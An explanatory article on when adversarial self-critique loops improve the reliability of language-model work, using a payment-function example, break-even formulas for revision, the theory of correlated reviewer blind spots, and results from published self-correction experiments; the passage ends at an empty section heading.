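# When adversarial self-critique by language models improves reliability in technical work

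## What a self-critique loop is and what it is meant to improve

In a self-critique loop, a language model (the generator) drafts a piece of work, a critic looks for faults in the draft, and the generator revises it, once or several times. The critic may be the same model under another prompt or a different model, so "self" is used loosely. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the related term "self-correction" just as broadly, for any method in which language models refine language-model output at the time of answering, with or without outside tools. Engineers and researchers now put code, designs, calculations and data analyses through such loops, often with an adversarial instruction, a prompt that tells the critic to refute or break the work instead of assessing or improving it.

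A self-critique loop is meant to improve reliability, which is the chance that the delivered work is correct. Work that reads better or has been reviewed more times is more reliable only if it is also more likely to be correct.

### A payment function in three passes

Take an online shop that asks a model for a function to charge a customer's card. The payment service sometimes fails to answer, so the function should try again. The shop's requirements also mention that the checkout page gives up after ten seconds. The generator writes this:

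```
def charge(card, amount):
    wait = 1
    for attempt in range(5):
        try:
            return payment_service.post(card, amount)
        except Exception:
            time.sleep(wait)
            wait = wait * 2
```

The function makes up to five attempts and waits after each failure, first for one second and then for twice as long each time. It looks sensible. It has four defects:

- If the service takes the money but its reply never arrives, the function registers a failure and charges the customer again.
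- It treats a declined card like a lost connection and tries the card five times.
- After the fifth failure it ends without raising an error, and the shop's other code, which watches only for errors, ships the goods.
- The waits add up to 31 seconds, including a pointless 16 seconds after the last attempt.

A critic now makes a pass, one complete reading of the draft. It reports the double charge and the missing error. It also reports, wrongly, that `wait` keeps its value from one call to the next, so that later customers wait longer. Every call sets `wait` back to 1, so the generator rejects that finding, citing the line, and repairs the other two. It fixes the double charge by adding an idempotency key, a unique code that lets the payment service recognise a repeat of the same request. A second pass, over the revised code, finds the declined-card problem, and the generator repairs that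 too. The third pass finds nothing. The shop's rule is to stop after the first pass without findings, or after five passes at most, so the loop ends and the shop gets its function. The function can still wait for 31 seconds, because the critic saw the code but not the ten-second requirement.

Two papers from March 2023 gave the practice its present form. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model writes a draft, then comments on it and revises it until a stopping condition is met. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among an actor, an evaluator and a "self-reflection" model that writes lessons from each failed attempt into a memory for the next one. The evaluator can be a language model, a hand-written rule or a program that runs tests.

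### The choices that define a loop

The shop could have run its loop differently at almost every step, and two procedures called self-critique may have little in common.

Self-critique loops differ in who reviews the draft. In same-session review, the model rereads its draft in the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) defines fresh-context review as review in a new session with no access to that conversation. Cross-model review gives the draft to a different model. A set of UT Austin course slides, *Models should verify each other*, gives the usual reasons for moving away from same-session review: the model's original diagnosis anchors its second look, and the same model family brings the same blind spots to the review. Another set of UT Austin slides gives sample prompts for same-session and fresh-context review. The same-session prompt is "Review the change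 you just made. Did you miss anything?" The fresh-context version saves the change to a file, opens a new session on that file and asks only for actionable findings. CrossAudit, a system described in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), enforces the separation between models and will not run if its configuration names the same vendor for generator and critic.

A self-critique loop can have a shared blind spot, where the generator makes an error and the critic misses it for related reasons. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem circularity and treat it as the main difficulty of self-critique. They argue that when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, the model's own feedback cannot supply what is missing.

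What the critic sees is a separate choice, though people often change both at once. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, writes the difference between fresh-context and same-session review as P(findings | artifact) versus P(findings | artifact, G), where G is the transcript of the conversation that produced the draft. Some of Song's critics also work without the original request. In the payment function example, such a critic could not discover the ten-second limit, however carefully it read the code. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's coding tool Claude Code, describes a fresh reviewer that gets the changed lines and the criteria but none of the reasoning that led to the change. At OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, gave their reviewer the whole repository and the means to run code. As Song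 points out, comparing a fresh-context critic that lacks the requirements with a cross-model critic that has them changes two things at once, so the result can't be attributed to either one alone.

Critique loops also differ in what the critic is told to look for. Self-Refine prompts for specific, actionable feedback, which may concern readability as much as correctness. Anthropic suggests having a fresh model try to refute the result, but warns that a critic told to look for gaps tends to come back with some even if nothing is wrong, and that fixing them all leads to needless defensive code. It recommends restricting findings to gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements. CrossAudit lets the critic report lesser matters but requires it to grade each finding as a blocker or as advice.

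A loop may also have an outside check: a test, simulation, proof checker, measurement or source comparison whose result does not depend on a model's opinion. For the payment function, a programmer could write a dummy payment service that takes the money, drops its reply and counts the charges. If the count reaches two, the function has charged twice, whatever either model argues. In Dong's CrossAudit, checks written in code run before the critic reads anything. They test whether each file parses, each quantity carries its unit and each number matches its source, and a failed check blocks the work whatever the critic reports. Kamoi and colleagues distinguish this kind of feedback from "intrinsic" feedback, which comes from the model alone, and "oracle" feedback, which uses the correct answer. They class one of the Reflexion experiments as using oracle feedback. People who need a model to find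 an answer don't have the correct one to check against, so such experiments provide little evidence about ordinary use.

A self-critique loop also needs a stopping rule. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four iterations, while Shinn and colleagues let the loop run until the evaluator judged the attempt correct. CrossAudit allows three rounds of revision by default. The critic may have access to its earlier rounds or start each round without them.

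Last, the loop needs a way to settle disputed findings. The shop let the generator overrule the critic about `wait`, and the generator was right, but a generator with the final word can also dismiss a true finding. In the procedure UT Austin teaches, the builder must answer every numbered finding exactly once. It may dispute a finding if it cites evidence, such as an existing test that fails on the old code, and the reviewer checks that evidence in the next round. A blocker that survives the last permitted round goes to a person, because reaching the round limit doesn't count as approval. CrossAudit computes its verdict by fixed rules. If the coded checks don't support a critic's blocker, the project's settings determine whether it blocks the work or goes to a person.

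### Two error rates

A critic can accept defective work or reject correct work. Counting either mistake requires ground truth, an independently established answer to compare with the critic's verdict. Song gets it by planting errors in documents and code, and Dong gets it by running test suites that the critic never sees.

For the payment function, the four listed defects can serve as ground truth. The first pass found two of them, so its recall, the share of real defects that the critic finds, was 50%. Two of its three findings were real, so its precision, the share of findings that are real defects, was 67%. Papers often combine the two into a single score, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum (57% here).

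We cannot tell from one defective function how often the critic rejects correct code. Suppose, with invented counts, that the shop runs its critic once over 100 functions, and thorough testing later finds that 20 are defective and 80 are correct.

| | Critic reports a defect | Critic reports none |
|---|---|---|
| **20 defective functions** | 15 caught | 5 missed |
| **80 correct functions** | 12 falsely rejected | 68 rightly passed |

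Recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, so the miss rate is 25%. The false rejection rate, the share of correct items that the critic calls defective, is 12 out of 80, or 15%. The two rates come from different rows of the table, and one can't be calculated from the other. A critic that called all 100 functions defective would have perfect recall, but it would also reject all 80 correct functions.

Precision, calculated from the first column, is 56%, since 15 of the 27 reports concern functions that are defective. This figure depends on how much of the work is defective as well as on the critic. If a better generator produced only 4 defective functions in 100, the same critic would catch 3 of them and falsely reject about 14 of the other 96. Its precision would drop to about 17%, even though its rates of detection and false rejection had not changed.

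Recall also depends on what one counts, and Dong and Song count different things. Dong counts a defective function as caught if the critic grades any finding on it a blocker, even if the objection is mistaken. Song matches each finding to a planted error by location and keywords, and lets it count for at most one error.

Union recall is the share of defects that at least one of several passes over the same draft finds. If a second critic had read the original payment function and reported the double charge and the declined card, each pass would have had a recall of 50%, and the two together 75%, because both found the double charge. False rejections also accumulate across passes. Suppose a second pass over the shop's 100 functions flags 2 of the 5 defective ones that the first pass missed, and 7 more of the correct ones. Union recall rises to 85%, but the false rejection rate for the pair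 rises from 15% to 24%. For this reason, Dong reports every union recall beside the share of correct code that at least one of the same passes flags.

How to trade one error against the other depends on their costs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), an OpenAI paper on critics for code, leaves the right balance open for its own use, the training of models. For a reviewer that serves human programmers, Trębacz and colleagues want findings that maximise

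P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

where P(correct) is the chance that the finding is real, C_saved the damage it would avert, and the other terms the cost of looking into it and of being misled. A doubtful finding about double charges may be worth a programmer's time. A certain one about a typo in a comment may not be. They chose to give up some recall for precision, on the grounds that people switch off a noisy reviewer.

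### Finding, repairing and assuring

A self-critique loop can find a fault, repair it, or justify more confidence in work that it leaves unchanged. A loop that does one of these well does not necessarily do the others well.

Finding a defect and repairing it are different operations. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), another survey, defines a critic as a function that takes the task *x* and the output *ŷ* and returns feedback *c*, and a "refine model" as a function that takes *x*, *ŷ* and *c* and returns a new output. The repair can fail even when the critic's feedback is correct. For instance, the generator might have created the idempotency key inside the `for` loop. Every attempt would then carry a new key, the service would treat each one as a new payment, and the customer would still pay twice, even though the critic had reported the defect correctly and the generator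 had marked it as fixed. Revision can also introduce errors. A generator that acted on the false finding about `wait` might have rewritten a correct line. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, therefore tested the two abilities separately. They asked models to locate the earliest mistake in a chain of reasoning, then, in a separate experiment, gave a model the location and asked for a correction.

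Assurance concerns the work in which the critic finds no problems. Before review, 20% of the shop's functions were defective. The critic passed 73 of them in one reading, and 5 of those, or about 7%, were defective. Its clean reviews therefore provide real assurance, because a function that has one is less likely to be defective than a function that doesn't, even though its code hasn't changed. A critic that passed everything would give all 100 functions clean reviews and leave the chance of a defect at 20%. Those reviews would provide only apparent assurance, which is added confidence without a lower chance of error. Someone who sees only a single clean review cannot tell which kind of assurance it provides.

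The same problem occurs in human safety work. Rae and Alexander (2017) studied four major accidents, and in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* they divide safety work into "ensurance" (making a system safer), "assessment" (learning how safe it is) and "assurance" (demonstrating its safety to others), which are close to repairing, finding and assuring. An activity shows "probative blindness" when it gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems." They observe that regulators typically assume an activity that demonstrates safety would have revealed any danger. Trusting a clean code review requires the same assumption. The payment critic had no way to object to the 31 seconds, so its failure to object gave no information on that point, however many passes it made. Rae and Alexander attribute the blindness to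 a particular use of a technique, not to the technique itself, which fits this case because the same critic might have caught the fault with the requirements in its prompt. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

To show that a critic finds faults, researchers need to score its verdicts against ground truth on both correct and defective items. To show that the loop repairs work, they need an outside check before and after revision, with a count of what went from wrong to right and from right to wrong. To show that work the critic passes is more reliable, they need to compare the share of it that later proves defective with the same share for all drafts. The available evidence consists of theory about when a second look should help, controlled experiments on problems with known answers or planted errors, tests of critics on defects from real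 projects, and accounts of systems in daily use.

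## When repeated review should help, in theory

A round of critique and revision can fix errors, but it can also introduce them into correct work. Whether it helps on balance depends on how often it does each and on how much of the work was correct to begin with.

### The break-even point

Suppose that a share *a* of the drafts is correct before a pass. The pass turns a share *r* of the wrong drafts into right ones (the repair rate) and a share *b* of the right drafts into wrong ones (the damage rate). The correct drafts afterwards are those that were right and survived, plus those that were wrong and got repaired:

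new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r

The gain is (1 − a)r − ab, which is positive only if

a < r / (r + b)

Suppose a review pass repairs 30% of wrong drafts (r = 0.30) and spoils 5% of right ones (b = 0.05). It then improves accuracy only if the generator is right less than 85.7% of the time. A generator that is right 60% of the time improves to 69%, but one that is right 95% of the time falls to about 91.8%, even though the pass is six times as likely to repair a given wrong draft as to spoil a given right one. Out of 100 drafts from the second generator, the pass repairs an average of 1.5 of the 5 wrong ones and spoils 4.75 of the 95 right ones.

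Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the same condition as r > b × a/(1 − a), where r is the repair rate, b is the damage rate and a is the generator's accuracy. The required ratio of repair to damage rises quickly as the generator improves. The repair rate has to exceed three times the damage rate at 75% accuracy, and nineteen times at 95%. At 95%, a review pass that spoils more than about 5.3% of the correct drafts lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

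In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked open-weight models to reconsider their answers without new evidence. Llama-3.1-70B, on yes/no reading questions, and Llama-3.1-8B, on school arithmetic problems, both corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The larger model changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, and the smaller model changed 19.1%. Yet the larger model lost 1.1 points of accuracy and the smaller gained 25.5. The larger model started at 89% accuracy, just above the threshold of about 87% beyond which revision lowers its accuracy, while the smaller started at 17%, far below its threshold of about 65%.

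In a self-critique loop, *r* and *b* depend on both the critic's flags and the generator's revisions. The shop's critic flagged 15 of 20 defective functions and 12 of 80 correct ones. Suppose the generator repairs 80% of the defective functions that the critic flags and breaks a third of the correct ones that it flags. Then *r* = 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 and *b* = 0.15 × ⅓ = 0.05, and one pass raises the share of correct functions from 80% to 88%. If the shop switches to the better generator, the same loop lowers the share from 96% to 93.6%. The shop could keep the loop but reduce *b* by letting the generator reject findings that it can refute, or by discarding any revision that fails a test the draft had passed.

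Raising *r* may take more than better error detection. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) describes an experiment in which five models were told which of their answers to four-option questions were wrong, but not the right answers. This perfect detection improved accuracy over ordinary self-reflection by 1.1 to 7.4 points, depending on the model. For comparison, a model that dropped its first answer and guessed among the other three would repair a third of its errors.

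The formula treats all work as either right or wrong and all mistakes as equally serious. Three passes reduced the payment function's defects from four to one, but under the formula this is no improvement because the function is still wrong. Differences in seriousness are easier to include than partial improvements. Zhang gives each spoiled answer a weight λ relative to each repaired one, which changes the threshold to r/(r + λb). If breaking a working function is three times as bad as leaving a broken one alone, the threshold in the first example drops from 0.857 to 0.667.

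### Many rounds of revision

If *r* and *b* stay the same from pass to pass, the threshold is also where the accuracy ends up. Write a* for r/(r + b), a₀ for the accuracy of the first drafts and aₜ for the accuracy after *t* passes. Each pass multiplies the distance from a* by 1 − r − b:

aₜ − a* = (1 − r − b)ᵗ (a₀ − a*)

With r = 0.30 and b = 0.05, the factor is 0.65. The generator that starts at 60% rises to 69%, 75% and 79% over the first three passes, while the one that starts at 95% falls to 91.8%, 89.6% and 88.3%. Both approach 85.7%, so after enough passes the quality of the first draft has almost no effect on the result.

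Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, proved this and then tested it. They measured the two rates in a single round, used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and reported a close fit across eight models and eight datasets. They also artificially set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct to values from 0% to 100%, and the model converged on the same final accuracy each time. They call that value an upper bound, but this is true only for a generator that starts below it.

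When b = 0, the formula gives a limit of 100%. Yang and colleagues simulated this case with an oracle that stops the loop as soon as the answer is right. A complete outside check would have the same effect if the generator has some chance of solving every problem.

Their test made the assumption of constant rates more likely to hold, because the prompt only repeated the question and the model saw only its latest answer. Even so, they show constant rates for only one model. There are good reasons to expect the rates to drift in a review loop used for real work.

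One reason later passes help less is that some wrong drafts are harder to repair than others. Suppose each pass has a 60% chance of repairing any draft in the easier half and no chance of repairing the rest. The first pass then repairs 30% of the wrong drafts, the second repairs 17% of those that remain, and the third repairs 8% of what is left after that. The rate falls because a growing share of the remaining drafts can't be repaired, even though the critic and the generator are no worse than before. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which accuracy rarely kept rising after the first one or two rounds and often fluctuated instead.

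Better generators may also leave harder errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that strong models make fewer but "deeper" mistakes, in how they set up a problem rather than in the arithmetic. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's. DeepSeek gained little after its first round, while GPT-3.5 kept improving through the third. If this hypothesis holds beyond the handful of models it is drawn from, a better generator has a higher *a* and a lower *r* in the break-even formula, and both make repeated review less likely to help.

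The rates also depend on what goes into the prompt. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material that another model had written to help, it broke 100. Zhang tried five wordings of the request to reconsider on the same initial answers and found that more forceful instructions to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones. Asking a model to look for faults is different from pressing it to change its answer, but an adversarial instruction could easily have the same effect if the generator treats every finding as requiring a change.

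Finally, an average over one mixture of tasks may be inaccurate for another. Reitich fitted the two rates on arithmetic problems of five depths (the number of operations nested inside one another) and used them to predict accuracy on problems of a single depth. The predictions were off by 7.1 points on average, compared with 3.8 points when each depth had its own rates. A team that measures its threshold on routine functions therefore shouldn't assume that the same threshold holds for difficult ones.

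### What a clean pass is worth

A shop may also run review passes only to decide whether to trust a function, without revising it. Suppose each function has a 20% chance of containing one defect, a pass catches 60% of defects on average, and the critic raises no false alarms. After three clean passes, how likely is it that the function has a defect?

If every defect has the same 60% chance of detection, independently at each pass, then three passes miss 0.4³, or 6.4%, of defects. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a function with three clean passes is defective is

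(0.2 × 0.064) / (0.2 × 0.064 + 0.8) = 1.6%

Now suppose that defects come in two kinds. Each pass has a 6/7 chance of catching any given defect of the first kind, which makes up 70% of the total, and never catches the other 30%. A pass still catches 60% of defects on average, because 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6. But three passes now miss 0.7 × (1/7)³ + 0.3, or 30.2%, of defects, and a function with three clean passes has a 7.0% chance of being defective.

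| Clean passes | Chance of a defect if all are equally detectable | Chance of a defect if 30% are undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 7.0% |

The first clean pass provides the same evidence in both cases, so a benchmark that scores a critic on one reading and reports 60% recall can't show which case applies to the shop. A second pass can distinguish them, because it catches 60% of the defects that the first pass missed in the first case and only 21% in the second. The overlap between passes can therefore help to estimate how many defects remain.

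In the last column, everything after the second or third pass is apparent assurance. The ten clean reviews are real, and the first of them did cut the risk by more than half, but someone who multiplied the miss rates together would believe the function to be thousands of times safer than it is. (False alarms would leave fewer functions with a clean record. They wouldn't change these percentages if they struck sound and defective functions equally often.)

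*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) similarly separates detectable errors from blind ones, in systems where a verifier decides which outputs go to a teacher model for correction. Rejection and correction reduce the detectable errors each round but leave a floor of blind ones. In this setting the floor can fall, because training on the corrected cases also improves the model on some errors that the verifier never flagged. In the paper's synthetic study, blind errors fell from 33.4% of outputs to a predicted floor of 24.9%. A loop that only revises one draft, without retraining anything, doesn't get this additional improvement.

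### Why separate reviewers miss the same defects

Engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when designers of flight-control systems considered having several teams write the same program independently and combining the results by vote, hoping that the teams would make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs written by teams that never talk to each other should still be expected to fail on the same inputs.

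Their argument carries over to reviewers. Let m(x) be the chance that a reviewer, picked at random from some population, misses defect *x*. Two reviewers picked separately both miss that particular defect with chance m(x)². Averaged over all defects, the chance that both miss is the mean of the squares, which is always

(mean miss rate)² + variance of m(x)

The variance measures how much the defects differ in difficulty. It is zero, and the reviewers fail independently, only if every defect is equally hard to find. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Neither coin influences the other, but both land tails 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent, because they are tossed under the same condition.

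The table's figures for two clean passes come from the same calculation. The mean miss rate is 0.4 in both columns, and its square is 0.16. When 30% of defects are undetectable, the variance adds about 0.154, so two passes miss 31.4% of defects instead of 16%. Repeated fresh-context passes by one model with the same prompt fit the theory well, since each is a new draw from the same population. Passes within a single session could do worse, because the model can read its earlier reviews and follow their conclusions.

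Even a small variance in difficulty across inputs matters when reliability is already high. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical case they thought plausible, in which a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and no input causes more than 10% of programmers' versions to fail. If versions failed independently, voting among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the uneven difficulty included, it takes seventeen.

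They also showed that adding versions can make a majority vote worse if more than half of the population fails on some inputs. The same can happen in loops that keep only the findings most critics confirm. If each of three critics misses a defect 60% of the time, a loop that accepts a single report misses it 21.6% of the time. A loop that requires two reports misses it 64.8% of the time, which is worse than using one critic. Voting reduces false alarms but makes the loop miss more of the hardest defects.

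### Different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's reviewers all come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, generalised the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. If one method misses defect *x* with chance m₁(x) and another with chance m₂(x), the chance that both miss becomes

(mean of m₁) × (mean of m₂) + covariance of m₁ and m₂

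When the defects that are hard for one review method are easy for another, the pair does better than two independent reviewers would, because the covariance between the difficulties is negative. Repeating a single method can't produce this gain, because the covariance is then a variance, which can't be negative.

Suppose that half of the shop's defects are visible in the code alone, and the other half show up only when someone compares the code with the requirements. A code reader misses 10% of the first kind and 70% of the second. A requirements checker misses 70% of the first kind and 10% of the second, so each reviewer misses 40% overall. If misses were independent, two passes would miss 16% of defects. Two passes by the code reader miss 25%, because the variance in its miss rate across defects adds 9 percentage points. One pass by each reviewer misses only 7%, because the covariance between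 their miss rates is negative and subtracts 9 points. The second reviewer can be weaker than the first and still help more than a repeat pass. If the requirements checker missed 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second, or half of all defects, the pair would miss 11%.

In *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) later applied this kind of model to finding faults in a single program, which is closer to what a critic does. They concluded that the value of a combination depends on the interaction between how effective each technique is and how far their misses depend on one another. The two critics with the highest individual recall therefore aren't necessarily the best pair.

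The same algebra applies when a generator replaces the first reviewer, with m₁(x) as the chance that the generator makes a particular error and m₂(x) as the chance that the critic would miss it. The two share a blind spot when the covariance is positive, meaning that the generator tends to make the errors that the critic tends to miss. Errors then get through at a higher rate than the product of the two averages. Using a different model, or a different kind of check, may reduce the covariance. The theory doesn't determine how large it is for any real pair of models, so it has to be measured.

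### When judging is easier than producing

The usual explanation for how a model acting as critic could catch errors it made as generator is that judging work is easier than producing it. A finished sudoku, for example, takes much less time to check than to solve. Similarly, a generator writing a payment function has to handle every way in which a payment can go wrong, but a critic can show that the function is defective by finding just one that it mishandles, such as a charge that goes through while the reply gets lost.

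A model may have some usable information about its own mistakes that didn't reach the draft, though presumably not about all of them. If its only signal were the one that led it to prefer an answer, that signal would still favour the answer on review, and the model could never conclude that it was wrong. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) sets out this problem and reports evidence of a second internal signal, distinct from the probabilities that the model assigns to its output. This signal predicted which errors the model could correct, while measures based on the model's behaviour did not.

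The advantage of judging over writing is also greater for finding defects than for ruling them out. One counterexample proves that a function is defective, but a clean review amounts to a claim about every input and every sequence of events, which can be harder to check than the function was to write. The ease of judging is therefore a much stronger reason to take a well-supported finding seriously than to trust a review that found no defects.

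Some defects are no easier to spot than to avoid, sometimes because the model lacks the necessary knowledge. Suppose the payment service deletes idempotency keys after an hour, and the shop resubmits failed orders overnight. A model that doesn't know about the one-hour limit can't write the function correctly or see what is wrong with it. Another review pass wouldn't help unless the model also had the service's documentation.

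Other errors come from an ambiguous specification. For example, it might not say whether a payment function should abandon the payment when the checkout page times out after ten seconds, or finish in the background and email the customer. If the generator and critic both assume the function should abandon the payment, the critic will correctly confirm that the code matches that interpretation. A good critic might usefully report that the requirement is unclear, but only the shop can say which behavior it intended.

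The hardest error to catch is probably one in a premise that everyone shares. Suppose the requirements give amounts in pounds, but the payment service expects pence. Code that follows the requirements will charge customers a hundredth of the price, and a reviewer who reasons more carefully from the same requirements will only confirm that the code is right. An outside test will also miss the error if its author takes the expected values from the requirements, but will catch it if it measures how much money leaves a test customer's account.

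For defects like these, the miss rate is close to 1 for any critic with the same knowledge and materials. They belong to the undetectable 30% in the earlier example until someone supplies the missing knowledge or materials.

### A proposed limit on self-evaluation

Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, tries to turn the idea of a shared blind spot into a theorem. The preprint has not been through peer review, and it offers a mathematical argument without experiments. Let T be whether the draft is correct, G the draft, S the critic's score, and Z a hidden variable that describes the failures that generator and critic have in common. Brilliant assumes that, for someone who knows G and Z, the score S carries no further information about T. It then follows that

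I(T; S | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G)

where I(T; S | G) is the amount of information that the score adds about correctness for someone who already has the draft. The proof is short. Learning S and Z together can't tell you less than learning S alone, and by assumption S adds nothing once you have Z, so S alone can't tell you more than Z does. The same ceiling applies to any number of critiques, provided that all of them together add nothing once Z is known.

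The proof is sound, but whether it applies depends almost entirely on its assumption. A critic reads the task as well as the draft and can sometimes work out the answer independently. In the earlier example, let Z record whether a function falls in an area where the critic can detect defects. In the detectable area, the critic catches six defects in seven, so its verdict is informative even when Z is known, and the assumption fails. The assumption holds only in the blind area, where the critic adds nothing. Brilliant accepts that the assumption describes one kind of failure, not self-evaluation in general.

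The theorem also puts few restrictions on Z. Z can even be the critic's score itself, which makes the assumption trivially true and the bound uninformative. Brilliant concedes that Z can be fitted after the fact, and that the bound may be high even when Z is well chosen. For the bound to be useful, someone would have to define the blind spots in advance, from separate data, and show that they reveal little about correctness. The preprint suggests using an existing catalogue of model errors for this, but doesn't do it.

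Measuring a critic by information alone has a further problem. If the draft restates the task, as code with its requirements in a comment might, a reader with unlimited time could work out from the draft alone whether it is correct. I(T; S | G) would then be zero even for a flawless proof checker, because it leaves out the work a checker or critic does to find out whether the draft is correct.

The preprint now makes a more careful claim about repeated review. The February 2026 version stated that several acceptances together provide no more information than a single evaluation. That doesn't follow from a ceiling on information, because one noisy evaluation may fall well short of the ceiling. In the mixed example, the second clean pass still lowers the chance of a defect from 9.1% to 7.3%. Brilliant's May version claims only the ceiling and adds a missing condition, that the critiques be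 jointly uninformative. Critiques can fail this condition even if each is uninformative alone. For example, if one critic flips a coin and a second matches it on correct drafts and contradicts it on wrong ones, comparing their verdicts reveals whether the draft is correct.

The two versions also differ on fresh-context review. In February, Brilliant presented it as a way to restore outside feedback with the same model. In May, Brilliant called it "an engineering heuristic, not a theoretical solution", because deleting the conversation doesn't change the model's parameters or any blind spots they contain.

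The preprint's most practical result, which doesn't assume a hidden variable, is that a critic's acceptance is only weak evidence that a draft is correct if the critic accepts nearly all wrong drafts. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a draft is correct by the rate at which the critic accepts correct drafts divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. For a critic that accepts 99% of wrong drafts, that factor is at most about 1.01. For the shop's critic, which accepted 85% of correct functions and 25% of defective ones, it is 3.4.

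## Self-correction on problems with known answers

When a problem has a known answer, a researcher can measure how often revision corrects wrong answers and how often it makes right ones wrong. These are the two rates in the break-even formula. The researcher records a model's first answer, asks the model to review and revise it, and scores both versions. Most experiments of this kind use mathematics or quiz questions. The first experiments led to a dispute over whether language models could correct their own reasoning at all.

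### The dispute over the early gains

In March 2023, Madaan and colleagues reported that their loop improved results by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, using three OpenAI models. The gains differed widely between tasks. In a dialogue task, GPT-4's revised replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its first drafts. The share of programs that GPT-4 sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. But on arithmetic word problems, ChatGPT and GPT-4 each gained 0.2 points, and GPT-3.5 gained nothing.

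Madaan and colleagues blame the arithmetic result on poor error detection. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its solutions, though about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Even if the other 6% were all wrong, ChatGPT would have caught fewer than a quarter of its errors. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points, so the models could fix some of their mistakes once they knew which answers to change.

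In October 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues retested self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, using three benchmarks on which earlier papers had reported large gains. GSM8K contains school arithmetic word problems, CommonSenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, and HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several facts. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

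| Accuracy (%) | First answer | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

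When an answer key determines which answers the model revises, correct answers are left alone, so every repair is a gain. But guessing alone could produce some of these repairs. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, so guessing among the options not yet rejected would fix, on average, half of the wrong answers within two rounds, compared with the 57% that GPT-3.5 fixed.

Without access to the correct answers, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the arithmetic problems. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. It changed its answers more often on CommonSenseQA, which Huang and colleagues attribute to wrong options that look relevant and to a prompt that pushes the model to choose a different option.

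The prompt for GPT-3.5 told the model to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues also tried milder wordings on two other models. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo only to verify its arithmetic answers and explain, its accuracy went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question out of 200. With the same prompt, Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 58.0% after one round and to 41.5% after two. Milder wording therefore avoided most of the damage to the stronger model, but it improved neither model's accuracy. The small samples make some of these losses uncertain, though GPT-4's fall from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K is a net loss of 13 questions out of 200, which is hard to attribute to chance.

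Huang and colleagues had a different objection to one of the gains that Madaan and colleagues reported. In the Constrained Generation task, the model has to write sensible text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt for the first draft didn't make clear that all of them were required, but the feedback prompt had the model identify missing ones. Self-correction raised ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, the first draft alone reached 81.8%, and the same self-correction procedure then lowered coverage to 75.1%. A shop that tells only its critic about the ten-second checkout limit would see a similar gain, but could get it with less computation by telling the generator.

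Kamoi and colleagues later reviewed this literature and asked whether self-correction can improve a model's best first answer, rather than one produced by a weak prompt. They found no earlier work showing that self-correction succeeds on general tasks when the feedback comes only from a prompted model. They did find that it works with reliable external feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and on a few tasks unusually well suited to it.

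### Feedback from tools and checkers

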